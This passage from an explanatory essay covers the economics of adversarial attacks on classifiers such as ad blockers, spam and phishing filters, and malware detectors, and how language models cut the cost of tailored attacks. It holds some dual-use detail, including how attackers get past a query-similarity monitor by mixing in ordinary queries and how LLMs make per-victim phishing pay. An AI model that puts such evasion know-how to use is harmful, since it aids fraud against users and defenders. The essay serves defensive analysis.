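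That company is AdGuard, whose developer presented three prototypes built on language models in Topciu (2025), *Beyond Filter Lists*. One of them judged posts on the social network X as images. All three worked, but AdGuard's *Google's Gemini blocked billions of bad ads* concludes that AI is not yet ready to replace filters. Ad-Shield says the visual approach was the most accurate and took 10 to 15 seconds. The visual blockers in Chrome's extension store are experiments. One of them, *Ad Detector Extension*, looks for advertisements in YouTube videos and has three users, according to its Chrome Web Store page.

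Few people use visual ad blockers, probably mainly because filter lists already work well on most sites. A network rule in a filter list also prevents the ad from downloading, which saves data and stops the advertiser's server from tracking the reader, whereas a visual blocker can judge an image only after it has arrived. Slowness is at most part of the reason, since Percival needed only 11 milliseconds per image in 2019. Because visual blockers have so few users, publishers have had little reason to try the attacks that Tramèr and colleagues designed.

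AI may be more useful for writing the filter rules. Ad-Shield expects it to cut the time between a new kind of advertisement appearing and a working filter from days to hours. Using AI this way would also remove some of the publisher's advantages, because the model could stay on the blocker company's own computers and run more slowly, and a person could check each rule before its release. Publishers could still try to fool the model to delay a new rule, but they would have no copy of it to test their attacks on.

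### Chrome's limits on extensions

Much of the contest now concerns what browsers let blockers do. Chrome's old extension system, Manifest V2, let a blocker inspect every request and decide what to do with it. Under Manifest V3, the blocker gives Chrome a list of rules in advance, and Chrome applies them. Clubic's *Quels sont les navigateurs encore compatibles avec Manifest V2 ?* explains that Chrome guarantees each extension room for 30,000 fixed rules and allows up to 30,000 more that the extension can change while running. A typical installation of uBlock Origin used over 300,000 rules.

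Google's stated reason is security, since a malicious extension could use the old access to steal passwords. Clubic reports that even critics accept part of this argument. Google is also the world's largest seller of advertising, so it may have a commercial motive as well. Weaker blocking creates a security risk too, because criminals sometimes spread malware through advertisements. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recommends ad blockers for this reason, according to Tech Times' *Google Kills uBlock Origin in Chrome June 30* (2026).

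Chrome 150 removed the last setting that kept the old extensions running. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Chrome's ad-blocking champion gets one last update before the curtain falls* that the final Chrome version of uBlock Origin came out in August 2026, days before the extension's planned removal from the store on 31 August. A reduced version, uBlock Origin Lite, works under the new rules. Firefox still supports the full version, and Brave has made an exception for it and three other extensions.

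These limits come from a change to the browser, which affected more ad-blocker users than any altered image could have and did not involve fooling a classifier.

### Advertisements inside the video stream

YouTube has tried to pressure users of ad blockers in several ways. In *The latest YouTube error message isn't a bug*, Jacobs describes videos that would not load until viewers turned off their blockers. New exceptions in uBlock Origin's filters seemed to bypass this block. In March 2026, GoogleWatchBlog reported that YouTube had begun to withhold comments from people using blockers.

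A more fundamental change is to join the advertisement to the video on YouTube's server. Que.es' *YouTube inyecta anuncios en el servidor* (2026) explains that both arrive from the same address in the same stream, so a network rule that blocks the advertisement also blocks the video. Some users who tried to block these advertisements got a frozen or black screen for the exact length of the advertisement.

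Que.es declared the contest over in May. Two months later, DuckDuckGo announced that its browser would block advertisements before and during YouTube videos on iPhones, Windows and Macs. The browser uses uBlock Origin's filter lists, according to Gizchina's *This Browser Now Blocks YouTube Ads for Free* (2026). So either YouTube had not joined all its advertisements to the video, or blockers had found another way to separate them.

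Other publishers may also move more of their advertising to servers. The industry body IAB Tech Lab complains that Apple can block advertising companies in Safari remotely, without notice or appeal. Its essay urges publishers to move the sale of advertising space and the identification of visitors out of the browser, according to Rijo (2026) in *IAB Tech Lab says Apple can block ad vendors remotely*.

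If advertisements and content end up in one stream, recognising advertisements by sight or sound could become useful again, because there would be no separate address to block. Internet radio already works this way, and an open-source player called AdblockRadio detects advertisements by their sound, then turns down the volume or changes the station. Tramèr and colleagues got an advertisement past it by adding noise that people could barely hear, so a video blocker that worked this way would probably have the same weakness. Even a perfect blocker might save the viewer no time, because if YouTube's server holds back the rest of the video until the advertisement is over, the blocker can only hide the picture and mute the sound.

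## What attacks cost and who gains, compared across the settings

A publisher who wants to get past an ad blocker can download it, test pages on it repeatedly, and earn money from every ad that gets through. Someone who puts stickers on a stop sign has none of these advantages. The table compares typical cases. Nudity filters have two rows because advertisers and abusers attack them differently.

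| Setting | Attacker | Access to the model | Feedback | Cost of an attempt | Reuse of a working attack | Gain | Penalty | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs | So far, researchers | Can test a car but not inspect its software | Immediate, one drive at a time | A printed sign and a trip | One place, some car models | No obvious income | Prosecution, especially after an injury | Road users |
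| Nudity filters, advertisements | Spammers | Hidden behind other checks | Delayed and ambiguous | A post, perhaps an account | Thousands of posts | Clicks and sales | Lost accounts | Users and the platform |
| Nudity filters, images of a real person | Individuals and the providers who serve them | Can query an image generator | Seconds | Almost nothing | One success is enough | Rarely money | Lost account, possible prosecution | The person pictured |
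| Malware | Criminal groups | Can buy the product or a private scan | Quick | About 15 cents a scan | Until vendors recognise it | Up to millions of dollars | Prison if caught | Infected people and companies |
| Email spam | Spammers | Can send mail to a test account | Quick | Under a hundredth of a cent | Until the filter retrains | A few dollars per million messages | Lost accounts and payment services | Recipients and mail providers |
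| Phishing pages | Phishers, often with a rented kit | Usually none | Slow, through blocklists | Little, with a kit | Many pages | Stolen accounts and money | Takedowns, sometimes prosecution | Victims and their banks |
| Ad blocking | Publishers and advertising networks | A full copy | Immediate | Almost nothing | Every visitor until the next update | Steady revenue | None if lawful | Readers who use a blocker |

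Access to a model is a poor predictor of how often people attack it. Phishers usually can't query a commercial detector, yet they constantly try to evade such detectors because a stolen bank account is so valuable. An attacker can buy a car and test signs on it, but hardly anyone would profit from fooling it.

In *Adversarial attacks that matter*, a talk he gave while at Google, Carlini judged attacks by whether they needed new ideas, hit a real system and assumed a realistic attacker. Attacks on visual ad blocking met all three criteria, though few people use that kind of ad blocking. The talk also said that malware attackers have almost no way to query the classifier. That is true of a vendor's own servers, but criminals could buy verdicts on their files from private scanning services.

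The people harmed are often not the ones who run the classifier. A platform may lose very little when its filter passes a sexual image of a private person, so it has little financial reason to improve the filter unless the law or bad publicity creates one. Apruzzese and colleagues warn against treating the contest as a zero-sum game, since an attacker's gain need not equal the defender's loss. For example, a prankster who makes a car misread a road sign gains a video at most but could kill pedestrians.

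### When an attack pays

A simple model puts these factors together. An attack pays when

N × (s × v − c) > F + P

Here N is the number of attempts, s is the share that get past the classifier, v is the average value to the attacker of each attempt that does, and c is the cost of an attempt. F is the set-up cost, which includes finding a version that works. P is the expected penalty, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by its cost to the attacker.

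The numbers below are assumptions, chosen to be easy to follow. The mass attack is a spam campaign against a filter that blocks 98% of its messages. The one-off attack is an email written to trick one company into a large payment. The filter would block 95% of such emails. One that arrives has a 10% chance of bringing in $500,000, so it is worth $50,000 on average.

| | Mass attack | One-off attack |
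|---|---|---|
| Attempts (N) | 100 million | 1 |
| Success rate (s) | 2% | 5% |
| Value of a success (v) | $0.001 | $50,000 |
| Cost of an attempt (c) | $0.000005 | $200 |
| Set-up cost (F) | $500 | $300 |
| Expected penalty (P) | $200 (0.1% of $200,000) | $1,000 (1% of $100,000) |
| Average profit | $800 | $1,000 |

The spammer earns an average of $0.00002 per message and pays a quarter of that to send it, which leaves $1,500 before deducting set-up costs and the penalty. The campaign breaks even at a success rate of 1.2%, so a filter that blocked 98.8% of messages instead of 98% would wipe out the profit. The phisher breaks even at a success rate of 3%.

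The spammer and the phisher face very different risks, which the two averages don't show. The spammer's income is fairly predictable because it comes from two million delivered messages. The phisher usually earns nothing, since only one email in 200 both arrives and works. A criminal group that sends many such emails can tolerate that risk more easily than someone who sends one.

A phisher can also try again. If the tries are independent, ten of them give a 40% chance of getting at least one email through. The formula still works for an attacker who stops at the first delivery, as long as N is the average number of attempts made, here about eight. The expected gain before set-up and penalty rises from $2,300 to about $18,500. Even if every extra attempt adds $1,000 of expected penalty, about $10,000 remains.

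The model works less well for an abuser who wants a sexual image of someone they know, because v is then not an amount of money and the abuser may ignore the risk of punishment. It also leaves out the harm to the victim, which can be enormous even when the attack is barely worthwhile for the attacker.

### Which term each defence changes

Different defences change different parts of the formula. The table applies one assumed change at a time to the spam campaign.

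| Defence | What it changes | Assumed effect | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | $800 |
| Rate limits | Number of attempts | 50 million messages instead of 100 million | $50 |
| Delayed feedback | Set-up cost | Finding a working message costs $1,000 instead of $500 | $300 |
| Frequent retraining | Set-up cost, paid again each time | The spammer needs four working messages | −$700 |
| Prosecution | Expected penalty | The chance of punishment doubles to 0.2% | $600 |
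| Blocked payments | Value of a success | Half of the sales fail | −$200 |

Doubling the chance of punishment removes a quarter of the spammer's profit but all of the one-off phisher's. Rate limits and retraining don't affect a single email that gets through on the first try. Different numbers would change the size of these effects, but a defence that makes an attacker pay the set-up cost again will always hurt most when that cost is a large part of the total.

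Retraining works best against an attacker who keeps using the same method. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that an attack that doesn't depend on the defender's model produces a stable kind of input, which the defender can collect and train on. Retraining helps less when the attacker recalculates the attack for each new model, because the inputs change each time.

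Monitoring queries makes it harder to find a working attack. Eykholt and colleagues tested this on an image classifier with two attacks, one with full access to the network and one that used only its scores. Without monitoring, both succeeded in all 100 trials, even after adversarial training. They then added a monitor that compared each new query with the previous 50 and raised an alarm if it was too similar to any of them. Against the adversarially trained network, the attacks succeeded before detection in only 7 and 13 of 100 trials.

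An attacker can hide the search by sending ordinary images between probes. Both attacks succeeded only about a quarter of the time with 35 rounds of ordinary queries after each round of probing, but almost always succeeded with longer gaps. To succeed reliably, the attacker therefore needs more than 35 rounds of ordinary queries for each round of probing, and has to guess how far back the monitor checks. The attacker can also avoid detection by spreading the queries over many accounts, unless the defender compares queries across all users.

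Each of these measures also affects honest users. A rate limit slows a charity's newsletter, and delayed feedback leaves an artist wondering why a picture has disappeared. Prosecution and blocked payments mostly spare them, but they need police or banks to act, often in several countries.

### How much accuracy is robustness worth?

Adversarial training lowers the attacker's success rate directly, usually at some cost in accuracy. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, a paper from a 2025 conference on AI ethics, work out when that exchange is worthwhile. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. If every error costs the same, the two models break even when

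z = A × p

If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, a robust model would have to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having, a loss of no more than 0.95 percentage points. In *VanillaBench*, even the smallest average loss for adversarially trained image classifiers was 3.5 points.

The calculation favors the robust model because it assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust one handles attacked inputs as well as any others. It also leaves out the computation needed for robust training, which Raff and colleagues put at 100 to more than 1,000 times the usual amount.

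The assumption of equal costs matters a great deal, though, as the paper acknowledges. A fraudster who gets a loan approved may move the money abroad, while an honest customer approved by mistake will often repay the loan. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the formula allows a loss of about 8.7 points instead of 0.95, and many robust models would qualify.

Attacks are also far more common in some settings than in others. If half of all incoming mail came from people trying to evade the filter, the formula would allow a loss of 47.5 points. That figure is far too high, because the formula assumes that ordinary filters stop no spam, when they stop most of it. Still, robustness is clearly more useful in a spam filter than in a program that sorts a company's own documents.

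### Should defenders worry about adversarial examples?

Researchers and security companies have disagreed for years about what attacks cost and who gains from them. Much of the disagreement comes from the kinds of attack researchers choose to study.

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they are free to change. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to keep it watchable, but can crop the picture heavily because the viewers want the stream to survive. A malware author can write any program that does its job. A thief unlocking a stolen phone can show its camera anything. The most restricted attacker has to change a given input so little that nobody could notice. Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing real case that required this, although well over fifty papers on defences had assumed a similar restriction. In their best-known example, knocking over a stop sign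 is easier than designing a subtle sticker and fools the car every time.

Later cases weaken this argument a little. A publisher benefits from a pattern that readers don't notice, and someone who wants a clean edit of a photograph can't cover it in noise first. But neither needs the change to be completely invisible, so there is still no clear example of the strict rule.

The survey by Apruzzese and colleagues shows that research was still far from common attacks a few years later. It covers 88 papers from four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% ran experiments on images, while only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusions. Only 20% tested real systems, 89% considered only neural networks, and 27% never mentioned economics. More than half of the papers tried to measure the cost of an attack or defence, but they often left out human labour, which mattered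 more than the number of queries in the phishing contest.

Practitioners seemed unconcerned about attacks on their models. In a survey of 28 companies published in 2020, most did not know how to answer questions about such attacks, and only six were ready to assign staff to making their models robust. That year, the research firm Gartner predicted that 30% of cyberattacks would involve adversarial examples, stolen models or poisoned training data by 2022. Apruzzese and colleagues found little sign of this when they searched for incidents in August 2022.

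They conclude that real attackers use simple methods and that companies are right to deal with the most common threats first. Raff and colleagues go further and argue that most companies have no immediate need for robust models. In their view, an attacker with full access to a model usually also has an easier way to do harm, and attacks based on partial knowledge of the model are much less reliable. They recommend restricting who can query a model, retraining it every few months, and adding rules that don't depend on machine learning. They make exceptions for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others.

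A Chinese tax fraud supports the case for simple precautions. The fraudsters animated photographs of other people with a deepfake app and fed the result to a facial recognition system through a modified phone that bypassed the camera. This evasion attack earned them $77 million. Eykholt and colleagues note that the recognition system apparently allowed unlimited attempts. Limiting the attempts or requiring registration in person might have stopped the fraud without any change to the model.

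The opposing view is that a defence should be able to withstand a capable attacker, because its owner can't choose who attacks it. Secrets also leak, as when researchers found facial recognition company Clearview AI's private source code and login credentials on a badly configured server, where anyone could have taken them. Raff and colleagues agree that robust models should be part of the response to such a leak, but only as a second line of defence.

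Their own case studies show how hard it is to decide when other precautions are enough. They accept that Cylance needed a robust model, since anyone could buy and study the product. They say the Proofpoint email filter needed no particular fix because the rest of the detection system still worked, and they cite Proofpoint's own response. But the researchers who copied that filter reportedly got malicious emails past the live system, so the other parts did not stop every attack.

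Another objection is that nobody counts the evasions that succeed unnoticed. For instance, the sample of phishing pages from July 2022 could not include any that the detector had confidently passed. The shortage of recorded cases is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

Random audits can narrow this gap. Raff and colleagues suggest thoroughly checking a random sample of a model's decisions, which puts a statistical limit on how common attacks are. If experts check 1,000 randomly chosen items that a filter passed and find no evasions, the true share of evasions is probably below 0.3%. On a service that passes a million items a day, there could still be up to 3,000 evasions daily. Audits work well for pictures and web pages, because most attacks on them are meant to fool the classifier while leaving the content recognisable to people. Malware is harder to audit, since an expert may need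 hours to work out what a file does.

The evidence so far favours fixing ordinary weaknesses first in most systems. It is much less reassuring for products that attackers can test on their own machines, such as antivirus software and ad blockers, where access limits and query monitoring don't help. Raff and colleagues expect adversarial attacks to eventually become the easiest route if companies improve only their conventional security, so they want long-term plans to include robustness.

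### How AI changes the attacker's costs

AI could also shift the balance by making attacks cheaper. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) uses a profit formula much like the one above, multiplying the profit per victim by the number of victims and subtracting the cost of developing the attack. Tailoring an attack has traditionally taken human work, so criminals had to choose between sending the same crude attack to millions of people and spending weeks on one rich target. A language model can do much of that work for each victim.

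The paper's main experiment concerned what happens after a break-in. The researchers searched half a million emails from the failed energy company Enron for passwords and other secrets. A conventional search tool found just over 300 passwords, and just under 70% of its results were correct. A language model found over 600, and more than 95% of its results were correct. The conventional search cost $1.50, while the cheapest suitable models cost about $60 to $100. By the paper's calculation, the extra expense was worthwhile if a stolen password was worth more than 40 cents.

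Falling prices may matter more than these results. Carlini and colleagues point out that a small model already did better than GPT-4 had at launch, at a hundredth of the price. Another hundredfold drop would cut the $60 to $100 cost to between 60 cents and $1, less than the conventional search costs.

In the profit model, cheaper tailoring makes it profitable to target people who were not worth the effort before. Suppose a tailored email has a 5% chance of getting past the filter and earns $2,000 on average if it does. Each attempt then brings in $100 on average, so an attacker who spends $200 of human time on it loses money. If a model writes the email for $2, the attacker makes an average of $98 per attempt, or $98,000 from a thousand people, before subtracting set-up costs and any penalty. The filter still blocks 95% of these emails, but that is no longer enough to make the attack unprofitable.

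Attackers can also tolerate the models' mistakes. If a tenth of attempts fail because the model made something up, the attacker loses only about a tenth of their income, but a mail provider that wrongly blocked a tenth of legitimate messages would lose its customers.

By late 2026, attacks had become faster and cheaper in practice. On 24 November, officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The attackers used security-testing software with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. In one case, an AI agent given very little instruction took 90 minutes to find and exploit a flaw at a healthcare organisation in Argentina.

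The officials also said that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything they had seen. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. In the model's terms, AI has lowered the set-up cost and the cost of an attempt, and greatly increased the number of attempts, without changing the methods.

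Many of these attacks don't have to fool a content classifier to get in. In the NCSC's annual report, 88% of incidents at large organisations began with flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or exploitation of remote access services, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Of these, only phishing usually has to get past a filter that judges a message or a page, while an attacker with a stolen password can log in without an adversarial example.

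A shortage of human labour can still limit attackers. When one American company contacted its attackers to give in to their demands, they replied that they were too busy, according to TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'*. Cheap attempts are worth less if nobody has time to collect the money, although criminals may automate that step too.

There is much less direct evidence that attackers use AI to evade classifiers. The closest is from threat analysts who told Johnson that hackers increasingly build new malware for each target, which makes it harder to group samples into families. That would undermine signatures and remove much of the engineering work that Konstantin Berlin of Sophos considered the expensive part of evasion. In an earlier forecast for the period to 2027, summarised by ISMS.online, the NCSC expected attackers to try to automate rapid changes to malware to avoid detection,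 among other steps.

None of these accounts reports what share of new malware gets past a classifier or how that compares with older malware, and none describes an attacker who calculated gradients against a deployed product. Malware written afresh for each victim might easily evade signatures, but a classifier or behavioural monitor might still flag it. The AI-run testing lab that Sophos uncovered is the clearest known attempt to automate the whole search, but there is no good evidence that its results improved. Automated attacks also leave more traces, as the NCSC officials point out, so an attacker who makes thousands of attempts gives the defender many chances to notice.
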